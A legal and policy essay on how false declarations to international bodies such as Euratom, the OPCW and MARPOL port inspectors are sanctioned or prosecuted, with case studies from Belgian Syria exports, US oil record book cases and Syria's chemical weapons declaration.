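A common offence solves the problem of states that have no suitable law to extend. Prosecutors also do not have to argue about whether an omission is a false statement, because the text covers incomplete statements and failure to disclose. But governments had to agree on the definition, the penalties and the thresholds, and the offence came 28 years after *Commission v Greece*. The EU can also oblige its members to legislate by a set date and take them to court if they do not, which few other organisations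 can do.

Even this offence covers only lies about money. A nuclear operator that gives the European Commission a false figure for its uranium has not cheated the EU budget, so the directive does not apply. The directive also does not bind Denmark.

Since 2021 the EU has also had its own prosecutor for these cases, the European Public Prosecutor's Office, in which most member states take part. It investigates fraud on the EU's finances and brings charges in national courts, which follow national procedure and set the sentence. But the decision to prosecute no longer depends on a national ministry that may prefer to drop the case.

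### Euratom: when the international body sanctions the company

The Euratom Treaty, which six European countries signed in 1957, created a nuclear safeguards system in which operators report directly to the European Commission rather than through their national governments. Under Article 78, anyone who operates an installation that uses nuclear material must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Article 79 requires operators to keep records and show them to the Commission, which has its own inspectors. The treaty therefore places duties on companies as well as states. EU operators' figures usually reach the IAEA through the Commission, which reports to it under the EU states' safeguards agreements.

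Article 83 lets the Commission punish an operator that breaks these rules. In order of severity, it can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits such as financial or technical help, place the operator under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. The administrators must be acceptable to both the Commission and the operator's home state. The operator can challenge a sanction before the Court of Justice. Member states must ensure that sanctions are enforced.

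The Commission has used even the third of these powers. In 1990 it placed Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German company that made reactor fuel in Lingen, under administration after the company shipped enriched uranium to the United States without accounting for it. The company challenged the decision in the Court of Justice and lost. The Commission did not need a German prosecutor to agree, and it did not have to prove to a criminal court that anyone had acted knowingly.

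Euratom does not make a false declaration a crime. The sanctions in Article 83 apply to the undertaking, so a manager who invents a figure faces no prison sentence or fine unless national law makes the lie a crime. The undertaking cannot be fined under Article 83 either. A warning does the company little harm, while taking away a power station's fuel would cut off electricity to people who had done nothing wrong. The Commission is therefore likely to find the lightest sanction too weak and the heaviest too damaging, except in unusual cases.

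Britain has used two of these arrangements. The 2000 Act, as it stood in 2004, referred to a safeguards agreement between the United Kingdom, Euratom and the IAEA, and British operators sent their accounts to the Commission. Britain left Euratom's system at the end of 2020. Since then, operators have reported to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which passes the information to the IAEA, and Parliament has relied on criminal offences where the Commission relied on Article 83. A British manager who breaks the accounting rules now risks prison, but no international body can put the company under administration.

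### Does a general law against lying cover an international body?

A country with a broad false-statements law might not need any of these arrangements. The best test of this is the US statute 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which applies to "any matter within the jurisdiction" of one of the three branches of the federal government. The IAEA and the OPCW are not part of any branch, so the statute covers a lie to an international body only if the subject also falls within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

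American courts read "jurisdiction" broadly. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court held that it covers matters in which an agency has the power to exercise its authority, even if the agency cannot make a final or binding decision. Federal appeals courts have also upheld convictions for false statements to state agencies and private firms when those bodies were spending federal money or carrying out a federal programme.

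The answer therefore depends on what part the government plays. A false tonnage sent to the Commerce Department is covered, even though the figure later goes to The Hague. The government arranges OPCW inspections of American sites under a federal statute, and officials escort the inspectors. If a manager at one of these sites lies to an inspector, a prosecutor would have a good argument that the lie concerned a federal matter, even if the manager spoke only to the inspector. The same reasoning applies to a lie told to an IAEA inspector at a plant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses.

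Section 1001 is difficult to apply when a company writes directly to an international body about something that no federal agency oversees. An application to an international AI body for approval of a training run could be such a case. The United States might pay part of the body's budget and vote in its meetings, but neither gives a federal department power over the application, so a court could well decide that section 1001 does not apply.

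Materiality is also hard to prove, because American courts usually ask whether the statement could have influenced the body that received it. If only an international body makes a decision, prosecutors would have to persuade the court that influencing a foreign decision-maker is enough, or find a decision by an American body that depended on the same statement.

Congress could remove the doubt by requiring companies to send a copy of every such statement to a federal agency that has to review it. The statement would then also be made to the government, within the agency's jurisdiction, and a lie in it could influence the agency's decision. Britain and Canada take a more direct approach by expressly making it an offence to lie to an international inspector.

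## How often are false declarations prosecuted, and with what result?

American prosecutors regularly win convictions of shipping companies for keeping false pollution records. In Britain, the reports to Parliament on the Chemical Weapons Act for 2017 and 2025 mention no prosecutions. Both countries make false declarations a crime, so the difference must come mostly from who detects them and who gains by prosecuting them.

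### The British chemical record

The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* requires the minister to report to Parliament each year on how the Act is working. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) covers declarations, inspections and licences, as does its predecessor BEIS's *Annual Report for 2017 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2018). Neither ministry states that there were no prosecutions. But officials would probably have told Parliament about a conviction for lying to the National Authority, because it would have been the most serious event of the year under the Act.

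No other country is widely known to have convicted anyone of making a false industry declaration under a chemical weapons law either, but this is much weaker evidence. The US Commerce Department, for example, can settle a case over a missing report without a trial, and a small settlement would attract little attention.

In 2025 the British authority collected information from about 350 organisations. Nine filed full declarations on Schedule 2 chemicals and none did on Schedule 3 chemicals, while 66 declared other organic chemicals. Another 253 reported only quantities below the thresholds. The OPCW inspected three industrial sites and two government facilities and left no issues unresolved. Its nine inspections in 2017 also left none.

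These clean inspections are some evidence of honesty, but only for the companies the OPCW visits. An organisation in the group of 253 gets no routine inspection for the chemicals it reports there, and it may be in that group because it lied about its tonnage.

### Isopropanol for Syria

A Belgian case is the closest to a conviction for a false chemical declaration, but prosecutors did not use a chemical weapons law. The case involved isopropanol, a common solvent and disinfectant that is also an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. Isopropanol is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but in September 2013 the EU began requiring a licence to export it to Syria at concentrations of 95 percent or more.

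Three Flemish companies continued to export controlled chemicals without licences, sending 24 shipments to Syria and Lebanon between May 2014 and December 2016, according to the summons described in Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018). The shipments included 219 tonnes of acetone and 165 tonnes of isopropanol, 96 of which went to Syria. Belgian customs said it had no indication that anyone had used the isopropanol to make sarin.

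Officials gave different accounts of what the companies had done wrong. A finance ministry spokeswoman told Middle East Eye that the charge was making a false customs declaration, because the companies had not listed isopropanol on the shipping documents. VRT NWS's *How did Belgian companies flout embargo against Syria?* reported that the interior minister told lawmakers the declarations had wrongly indicated that the goods needed no licence. The court's press judge said the case concerned exports without the required licences.

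In February 2019 the Antwerp court convicted the three companies and two managers. Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note on the verdict, describes the offence as a breach of the EU's sanctions on Syria, so the conviction appears to rest on sanctions law, which the customs service enforced in a criminal court. It is unclear whether the court also treated the false paperwork as a separate offence.

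The court suspended most of the total amount fined. The chemical wholesaler, AAE Chemie Trading, had to pay €50,000 of €346,443, Anex Customs €100,000 of €500,000, and Danmar Logistics €50,000 of €75,000. Anex had gone bankrupt in 2017, so the state may have collected little of Anex's fine. AAE Chemie's manager received a suspended sentence of four months, and a manager of the other two firms received 12 months in custody.

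The companies' defence shows why a prosecutor might prefer the sanctions charge, since a missing licence is much easier to prove than a knowing falsehood. The companies said that they had supplied the same private customers for over a decade, did not know they needed a licence, and had relied on an outdated customs database. They also said that customs had checked every shipment to Syria and never refused one. If a jury believed this, it could not convict them under a law like Britain's, which requires that the person knew the statement was false.

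The case might also have ended without a trial. Customs had offered AAE Chemie a settlement over the first part of its investigation, and prosecuted after the company did not accept it. Conviction counts therefore miss some violations that authorities settled.

Customs discovered that the licences were missing only after the goods had left Belgium. Journalists and the Syrian Archive, a group that documents abuses in Syria, found the trade independently in UN statistics, which showed Belgium as the only EU country still reporting exports of propanol or isopropanol to Syria. *German and Belgian prosecutors urged to shed light on exports* (TRIAL International, 2019) describes a separate shipment from 2014. When TRIAL International, a legal group, and two other groups told the Belgian and German customs authorities about that shipment, both replied that they had not known of it.

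Dutch prosecutors took a similar approach. Duane Morris reports that a Rotterdam court convicted a wholesaler's manager of exporting 128,000 litres of acetone to Syria in breach of the sanctions. He received a suspended three-month sentence and 180 hours of community service. The court acquitted the company because prosecutors had charged it only after it was wound up.

### The oil record book

The best-documented prosecutions for false records under a treaty involve ships. Water, fuel and oil leak from a ship's machinery and collect in the bottom of the hull as bilge water, which the crew must remove before it endangers the ship. MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, forbids the crew to pump this water into the sea unless a filter called an oily water separator has reduced the oil to less than 15 parts per million. Otherwise the crew must store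 it in tanks and unload it in port.

MARPOL also requires the crew to log these operations in an oil record book. As Judge Mendoza explained in *USA v. Korotkiy* (2024), the crew must enter each discharge without delay and keep the book for three years after the last entry. The book stays on board, where inspectors in any port can ask to see it, and nobody sends it to an international body.

Under MARPOL, a ship's flag state, the country where the owner has registered it, can punish violations anywhere in the world. A port state, which the ship visits, can punish only violations within its own jurisdiction, and must send the flag state any evidence of violations elsewhere. Many ships are registered in countries such as Liberia or the Marshall Islands, which may be far from the owner, the crew and the dumping.

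Congress implemented MARPOL through the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which makes it a felony to knowingly violate the treaty, the Act or the Coast Guard's regulations under it. The Act applies to foreign ships only in American waters or ports, so prosecutors cannot use it against the crew of a Liberian ship for dumping oil in the middle of the Pacific. In one such case, the Fifth Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, noted that the dumping broke international law but could not support a charge under the Act. The government had instead charged the engineer over the record book.

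The Coast Guard's regulation requires a ship to "maintain" an oil record book. The government argues that a ship entering an American port with a book its officers know to be false is failing to maintain one there, wherever they dumped the oil and wrote the entries. The Coast Guard applies the same reasoning to civil penalties, stating that the relevant time is when the ship entered American waters and presented the improper book.

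### How the courts accepted the theory

The Fifth Circuit was the first appeals court to rule directly on the theory, in *United States v. Jho* (2008). Kun Yun Jho was chief engineer of the Pacific Ruby, a Marshall Islands-flagged tanker that carried oil to ports on the Gulf of Mexico. The government charged him and the ship's owner with conspiracy, lying to Coast Guard officials (section 1001), and eight counts of failing to maintain the record book, one for each visit to an American port. The trial judge dismissed the record-book counts because he thought the offence had happened at sea and that international law left its prosecution to the flag state.

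Judge Garza, writing for the appeals court, reinstated them. He read the duty to maintain the book as a duty to ensure that it was accurate, "or at least not knowingly inaccurate", when the ship arrived. If only the act of writing counted, he reasoned, a crew could avoid the law by falsifying the whole book just before entering American waters. He also held that international law did not bar the prosecution, because a country has jurisdiction over foreign merchant ships in its ports unless it gives up that jurisdiction. The court did not decide whether Jho was guilty, or whether eight port calls with one false book amounted to eight crimes.

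The Second Circuit reached the same conclusion in *Ionia Management* (2009). The defendants argued that the crew had only possessed the falsified book in American waters and had written nothing false there. The court replied that maintaining a record ordinarily means keeping it reasonably complete and accurate. According to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Appellate Court Opinion Has Broad Implications for the Shipping Industry* (2009), the court also rejected shipowners' argument that the United States should hand such cases to the flag state.

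Five federal appeals courts had accepted the theory by October 2024, when the Ninth Circuit upheld the charge against Denys Korotkiy, chief engineer of a Liberian-flagged cargo ship. One of the three judges, N. Randy Smith, dissented because he thought "maintain" meant "preserve", as it does in related rules, and Korotkiy had preserved the book. On that reading, keeping a false book on board breaks no American regulation. The majority's reading fits the purpose of the treaty better, since a false record is no use to an inspector, however well it is preserved. Sixteen years of litigation, starting with the *Jho* appeal, might have been unnecessary if the regulation had contained the word "accurate".

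### A surveyor who certified a broken ship

In *United States v. Pena* (2012), a private inspector issued the false document. A flag state must certify that its ships have the equipment MARPOL requires, but it can delegate this to a classification society, a private organisation whose surveyors inspect ships and sign certificates on the state's behalf.

Hugo Pena surveyed the Island Express I in Florida in April 2010, while its owner was moving it to the Panamanian flag, and certified that it met MARPOL's rules on oil. Nineteen days later, Coast Guard inspectors found that the oily water separator did not work. Pumps and rubber tubes could carry waste from the bilge to the main deck, where it could run into the sea. Pena admitted that he had not tested the separator, because the chief engineer had told him it was broken.

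A jury convicted Pena of knowingly failing to carry out the survey and, under section 1001, of making a materially false statement. The trial judge acquitted him of conspiring with the ship's owner and operators, and sentenced him to five years' probation. On appeal, he argued that only Panama could prosecute a surveyor acting for Panama. Judge Anderson rejected the argument in *United States v. Pena* (2012), because MARPOL gives both the port state and the flag state power over violations in port. As far as the court knew, no American court had considered the question before.

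Pena signed the certificate on behalf of Panama, but section 1001 applied because the Coast Guard had authority to check the certificate when it inspected the ship. A lie in a document written for one government can thus be a crime under the laws of another that relies on it. This could matter for outside evaluators who certify a developer's safety tests for an international AI body.

### What crews reveal, and what they gain

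Most of the ship cases begin with a tip from someone on board. An engineer on the Pacific Ruby told the Coast Guard that the ship was dumping oil and that Jho had tampered with its monitoring equipment. The inspectors still concluded at first that the ship appeared to comply, and they found evidence supporting the engineer's account only at a later port.

In Korotkiy's case, a crew member emailed the Coast Guard while the ship was sailing from South Korea to San Diego. The book showed no transfers of oily bilge water between 22 March and 24 May 2022, though the crew had earlier recorded an average of 5.8 gallons a day. The ship's alarm records showed dangerously high bilge water in that period. The book also recorded transfers on 25 and 28 May, when no alarm had indicated a need for them. According to the Coast Guard, the officers had probably invented those entries after they learned of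 the email. The jury could compare the crew member's tip with the alarm records, which the ship's machinery had produced automatically.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $2M for Maritime Pollution Offense*, a crew member of the tanker Swift Winchester first complained to his employer, telling a superintendent at V.Ships Norway that a hose was sending waste oil into the sewage tank and from there into the sea. The company investigated and dismissed the chief engineer. The new chief engineer then had the crew clean an oily filter on deck, and the waste washed overboard. The ship visited two American ports in August and September 2022 with an oil record book that left out the discharges, and a crew member gave the Coast Guard photographs and video.

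Two weeks before the tanker P/S Dream reached New Orleans, a crew member sent the Coast Guard a video of oil going overboard, gCaptain reported. Another whistleblower started the case against Eagle Ship Management, which gCaptain says dumped more than 10,000 gallons of oily waste near the same port. The case against the Greek operator Eurobulk began with a crew member of its ship Good Heart, according to OKDIARIO's *En 2023 un ingeniero jefe de 72 años ordenó a la tripulación*.

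American law also pays rewards to people who report illegal discharges from foreign ships in waters under American jurisdiction, according to OKDIARIO's *Dos oficiales de un mercante griego falsificaron los registros del barco*, a Spanish news report on an earlier Greek case. The report says these rewards have made crews the main source of evidence against their own officers. A low-ranking sailor who reports a superior may never work for that company again, so a reward could make a large difference. Its effect is hard to separate from other motives, though, because the Swift Winchester sailor who complained to V.Ships could not have expected a reward for doing so.

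### Fines for companies, probation for engineers

The best count covers 2003 to mid-2008. According to a circular on the website of West P&I, a ship insurer, the Justice Department prosecuted about 80 shipowners and managers and 59 crew members for MARPOL-related violations in that period, or about 25 defendants a year. Some may have faced charges over pollution alone, so the number of false-record cases was probably lower.

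These prosecutions continued in 2026. In August, a federal court in Pennsylvania sentenced MSC Shipmanagement and the owner of the containership MSC Samira III (date from The Ritz Herald, *Shipping Firms Fined $1.75 Million for Concealing Oily Waste Discharges*). The ship's engineers had run fresh water through the oil monitor while pumping oily water into the sea, so that the monitor showed a clean discharge (Schuler 2026, *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges*). The crew then showed the false oil record book to the Coast Guard during two visits to Philadelphia.

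The U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $1.5 Million for Oil Record Book Offense* describes the case of the tanker Clipper Saturn, whose chief engineer ordered oil discharges while it lay at anchor off Togo. The court did not need to find that any of this oil reached American waters. The department's *Shipping Companies Sentenced to $2M Criminal Penalty for Concealing Oil Discharge* covers sentences in the case of the P/S Dream, and WorkBoat reports on sentencing in the case of the tanker Kriti Ruby.

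| Ship | Penalty for companies | Penalty for individuals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift Winchester (2025) | $2 million | None reported | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Good Heart (2025) | About €1.3 million and four years' probation | Chief engineer: about €1,700 and a year's probation | OKDIARIO |
| MSC Samira III (2026) | $1.75 million and four years' probation | Second engineer pleaded guilty, with sentencing due in September | Schuler |
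| Kriti Ruby | $4.49 million and five years' probation | Chief engineer: time already served and $5,000 | WorkBoat |
| P/S Dream | $2 million and four years' probation | Captain: eight months in prison | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Clipper Saturn | $1.5 million | None reported | U.S. Department of Justice |

Larger penalties usually involve other offences as well. Pacific Carriers, a Singaporean company, paid $12 million after also admitting that it had obstructed justice and failed to tell the Coast Guard about a hazardous condition on its ship, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Singaporean Shipping Company Fined $12m in a Multi-District Case*.

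Companies in these cases pay far more than the officers who gave the orders. In the Good Heart case, the company's penalty was more than 700 times the chief engineer's fine. This difference makes sense if the company saves money by dumping. But an engineer who expects only a small fine and probation may find it safer to falsify the book than to ask the company for repairs.

Companies usually plead guilty, so courts rarely test the evidence at trial. Probation can last four or five years and often includes a plan for complying with environmental law. In the Kriti Ruby and Good Heart cases, it also included outside monitoring. But the U.S. Department of Justice says the German company MST committed new offences while on probation. MST hid nine months of discharges from one ship and paid $3.2 million.

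### Why ships reach court and chemical forms do not

Falsifying a chemical declaration leaves fewer witnesses than dumping oil. Officers who order dumping usually need junior crew to connect hoses, run pumps and clean tanks, but one manager can change a tonnage on a declaration without help. The engineers who ran the process may know the true quantity but never see the form, and the person who files it may know only the false figure.

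Prosecution also depends partly on what inspectors can do with their evidence. The Coast Guard can board a ship, read its record book, compare it with the machinery and pass the evidence to its own criminal investigators. The OPCW's inspectors can only report a discrepancy at a British plant, and their report goes to the same office that sent the false figure to The Hague. Prosecuting the plant would mean telling other governments that Britain's declaration had been wrong.

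The United States gains from prosecuting ships. Many of the companies and crew are foreign, the fines are large, and courts often order extra payments to American conservation projects. The Kriti Ruby's owners paid $1.12 million of their total to the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation. The Coast Guard can also detain a ship and its crew, as it did with Korotkiy's, which costs the owner money. A flag state has weaker reasons to act, because it earns fees from the owner and may not be affected by the pollution. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the American prosecutions, though, since American companies such as Eagle Ship Management face the same charges.

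Ship operators and chemical companies also have different reasons to lie. A ship's operator who lies saves the cost of repairing equipment and unloading waste in port. A chemical company that declares its lawful business accurately has to fill in forms and may have to host an inspection, a small burden compared with the risk of prison. It has little reason to misreport unless it is hiding something worse. That would make false chemical declarations rarer even if no one enforced the law.

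Britain has too few inspections for their clean results to show how rare false declarations are. In 2025 at most 75 organisations filed full declarations on Schedule 2 or other organic chemicals, and the OPCW made three inspections in those categories, about one for every 25. At that rate, if one organisation in a hundred lied and inspectors always noticed, they would catch a liar only about once in 33 years. If one in five lied, they would catch about six in a decade, and a long run of clean inspections would be unlikely. The reports for 2017 and 2025 are therefore evidence against widespread lying, but they are consistent with an occasional false declaration.

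## What can keep a false declaration from reaching a court?

Even when inspectors catch a false declaration, the case may never come to trial. The government that should prosecute may have made the false declaration itself, and the best evidence may be held by international inspectors whom no court can summon. The suspect may claim a right not to answer questions, or may be in a country that won't extradite them. A constitution may also limit what a law based on a treaty can punish.

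### When the government is the liar

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, and Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. An international operation destroyed them, but the OPCW kept finding gaps in the declaration. Syria had amended it 17 times by September 2021, according to the Al-Bab blog post *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) lists 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised since 2014 as still open. They involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

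The OPCW could act only against Syria as a state. In 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017, three years after the declared stockpile left the country. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues, and Syria did neither. In April 2021 the member states suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. Abdulghany, the head of a Syrian human rights group, points out in an opinion piece, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*, that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. The suspension therefore did Assad's government little harm, and Al-Bab reported that the government became less cooperative.

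Inspectors gained access to the hidden sites only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, with the new authorities' help, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. On 15 June the new government amended the 2013 declaration. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the amendment added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

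The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, although the 19 issues were still open. The 2021 suspension was supposed to last until Syria had completed every measure, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), but the member states had since let the Council decide based on progress. The amended declaration is probably still incomplete. In early November, inspectors found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he doubted the declaration would ever be fully accurate.

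### Who could stand trial for Syria's declaration?

The amendment shows that the 2013 declaration was wrong, but a court would also have to know who caused the errors and whether they did so knowingly. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* calls the declaration "a deliberate fraud". The OPCW says only that it could not be considered accurate and complete. The UN ambassador of Russia, Assad's ally, told the Security Council in September that he had "reasonable doubts" even about the findings on Assad's government and wanted verifiable evidence, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). The documents Syria has handed over, more than 100,000 pages by its count, may show who drafted the declaration and what they knew.

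Syria is the most likely place for a trial, but it had no reported chemical weapons legislation in 2025, and a new offence could not normally punish a lie told in 2013. A general offence such as forgery by an official might fit better. The charges Syrian prosecutors are known to have brought concern violence. One trial opened in Damascus on 16 November 2026 with 26 defendants, 24 of them absent, on charges that include war crimes, murder and torture, according to Shafaq News' *Syrian court resumes trial of Al-Assad, former officials*. The court has declared Assad, who fled to Russia, a fugitive.

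Syria's foreign minister said in October that 18 other suspects were in custody and facing proceedings over chemical attacks. Shafaq News' *Damascus arrests ex-official linked to sarin production* (2026) reported that police had arrested a colonel in July and accused him of helping to supervise the production of about 20 sarin bombs. A prosecutor who can charge a man with making the bombs has little reason to charge him with failing to declare them. The false declaration is more useful as evidence that the defendants were hiding something.

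Courts elsewhere would have more difficulty. International law generally protects former officials from foreign courts for acts they performed for their state, and filing a treaty declaration is plainly such an act. Some courts make exceptions for war crimes and torture, but those exceptions would be hard to extend to a false list of facilities. The International Criminal Court couldn't try an official for lying to the OPCW, because that is not one of the crimes in its statute.

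A government can also protect a company by doing nothing, as Greece did with the maize traders. OPCW members cannot take such a government to a court like the EU's, and their main remedy has been to expose the people responsible. In 2018 they set up a team to identify who carried out chemical attacks, and the OPCW passes information to a UN body that prepares evidence for prosecutions. This has helped in investigating attacks, but no comparable team investigates who wrote a false declaration.

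### When the proof belongs to inspectors

Suppose the English plant that used 12 tonnes and declared 9 had been inspected after all. The operator denies the charge, and the prosecutor wants the inspector who drew up the mass balance to explain it to the jury. The convention's Verification Annex gives inspectors many of the immunities of diplomats, so no national court can try them or force them to give evidence, and their papers are inviolable.

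The OPCW's Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity from jurisdiction if the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the convention's implementation. The waiver must be explicit. The drafters probably had in mind an inspector accused of a crime, but nothing obvious prevents the Director-General from also letting an inspector testify voluntarily. The decision would be difficult because plant managers might tell inspectors less if they expected them to testify in court, and the OPCW depends on the managers' cooperation.

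Confidentiality is a separate obstacle. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave the OPCW, and under the convention's Confidentiality Annex the organisation may release information with the express consent of the state that the information concerns. Britain could consent to the use of findings about an English plant, but Assad's government would never have done so for findings about itself.

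Section 6744 of title 22 of the U.S. Code exempts confidential business information obtained under the convention from public records requests, but it requires officials to disclose that information for law enforcement and when it is relevant in a legal proceeding. They must keep it as confidential as they can without impairing the case. An official who willfully leaks it faces up to five years in prison. The section also applies to OPCW staff, although their immunity would protect them from trial unless the Director-General waived it.

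A prosecutor who obtains secret material still has to share it with the defence. The International Criminal Court's first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, nearly collapsed because the prosecutor had obtained many documents, mostly from the UN, on condition that they stay confidential. Some might have helped Lubanga, but the prosecutor could not show them to him or even to the judges. The judges halted the case in June 2008 and let it resume in November, after the UN and the other sources had agreed to let the judges review the documents.

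In the United States, a court could exclude an inspector's report if the inspector does not testify. The Supreme Court held in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that prosecutors could not prove that a substance was cocaine with a laboratory's certificate alone, because the defendant had a right to question the analyst. A court might still admit an OPCW report, since inspectors write it to verify compliance with a treaty rather than to convict anyone, but a careful prosecutor would not rely on that.

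Prosecutors can usually avoid the problem by collecting the evidence again. National officials escort the inspectors, the inspected state may keep part of every sample, and the police can get a warrant for the plant's batch records. The inspectors then supply only the lead, and the prosecutor's witnesses are a British official and the plant's bookkeeper. This works only if the evidence is still there. The OPCW reported that in January 2026 inspectors went to see 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that could have counted as chemical weapons, and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. Syria opened an investigation.

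The OPCW has begun to help national courts more directly. In October 2025 its Council approved faster destruction of chemical remnants in Syria. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *سورية ترحب بقرار منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* reported that, according to Syria's foreign ministry, the decision also asks for the inspectors' evidence to support national prosecutions, whereas earlier findings had gone only to UN bodies. Faster destruction could eliminate evidence that prosecutors need. The OPCW says that its plans must preserve evidence of chemical attacks, and Abdulghany wants samples and a documented chain of custody before anything is destroyed.

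### The right not to incriminate oneself

The law compels companies to make declarations, so a company may have to confess to a crime to answer truthfully. If a British notice requires a laboratory to declare which Schedule 1 chemicals it made last year, and the manager made one without the necessary licence, a truthful answer would give prosecutors evidence against him.

In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that a fraud trial was unfair because prosecutors had used answers the defendant was legally compelled to give. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness, and government inspectors questioned him about its efforts to prop up its share price during a takeover. He could have been jailed for up to two years for refusing to answer. Prosecutors later read the transcripts to the jury, and he was convicted. The answers contained no outright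 confession, but the court still found their use unfair because the prosecution had used them to attack his account.

The court limited the right to statements that depend on the suspect's will. The state can still use material that exists independently of it, such as documents seized under a warrant or a blood sample. In the laboratory's case, the batch records could go to the jury, but the manager's answer to the notice probably could not. The limits of the right are not entirely clear. In *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007), the court allowed Britain to punish car owners who refused to say who had been driving when a speed camera caught the car. It reasoned partly that people who choose to drive accept the rules that come with driving, and it might apply the same reasoning to a chemical company.

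The right not to incriminate oneself does not protect a false answer, because the lie is itself the crime. In *Allen v United Kingdom* (2002), the Strasbourg court rejected the complaint of a man convicted of cheating the tax authorities with a false schedule of his assets, which he had supplied under threat of a penalty. He had committed a new offence by lying, and the state had not forced him to admit an earlier one.

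Parliament made the same distinction in response to *Saunders*. The Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 amended a list of company and financial statutes so that prosecutors generally can't use compelled answers against the person who gave them, except in prosecutions for giving false answers. New Zealand's chemical weapons law has a similar rule.

Under the Fifth Amendment, no one in the United States can be made to testify against himself in a criminal case, but the Supreme Court has accepted an exception for records that the law requires businesses to keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to hand over the sales records that wartime price controls required him to keep, and the government could use them to convict him. In *Grosso v. United States* (1968), the court set out three conditions for this "required records" doctrine. The government's purpose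 must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the business would normally keep, and they must have taken on "public aspects" that make them comparable to public documents.

Chemical production records should meet all three conditions of the required-records doctrine. The reporting rules apply to paint and pesticide makers who are under no suspicion, whereas the federal gambling tax in *Grosso* applied almost entirely to people who were breaking state law. The doctrine fits a declaration less well than a logbook, because someone has to write the declaration for the government. But companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, so the question arises only for individuals.

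Even someone with a good Fifth Amendment claim has to refuse openly rather than lie. In *United States v. Knox* (1969), a gambler lied on a tax form that the law required him to file, and argued that a truthful form would have incriminated him. The Supreme Court let the prosecution under section 1001 go ahead because he could have claimed his right instead of deceiving the government.

### Suspects and evidence abroad

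A company can have its plant in one country, the manager who signed the declaration in a second and the server with the true figures in a third. The court in the first country then needs help from the other two. Most countries will extradite a suspect for trial only if the alleged act is a crime in both countries. Many apply the same rule, called dual or double criminality, before they share evidence. Many extradition treaties also require that the offense carry a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison in both countries.

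That threshold excludes several of the offences in national chemical weapons laws. Britain punishes an unanswered notice only with a fine, so no one could be extradited for it under such a treaty. The six-month maximums for withholding information in Singapore and for deceiving an inspector in New Zealand are also too low. Britain's false-statement offence qualifies because it carries two years. But if the manager has gone to a country that punishes false figures only with administrative fines, there is no dual criminality and the extradition fails.

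Whether a suspect can be extradited may depend on the charge, as the case of Ian Norris shows. The United States wanted to try Norris, the former head of the British engineering company Morgan Crucible, for fixing prices and for obstructing the investigation that followed. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he could not be extradited for price-fixing because price-fixing alone had not been a crime in Britain at the time. Obstructing justice was a crime in both countries, so Britain extradited him on the obstruction charges in 2010, and an American jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice. Most countries make it a crime to deceive the authorities, even where the conduct being hidden is legal. That should help a prosecutor seeking extradition over a false declaration, provided the other country's law covers lies on unsworn forms.

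Some countries will not extradite their own citizens. Germany's constitution allows Germans to be extradited only to EU states and international courts. Britain has left the EU, so a German manager who falsified an English plant's form could avoid extradition by returning to Germany. Germany might be able to try him itself, but it would need an offence that covers a false answer to a British minister, and laws of this kind usually protect only a country's own authorities.

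Article VII(2) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to give each other legal assistance, but this does little to solve the problem because the article does not mention extradition. The much stricter Convention against Torture requires a member state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. A similar clause for chemical offences would leave the German manager without a refuge if it covered false declarations.

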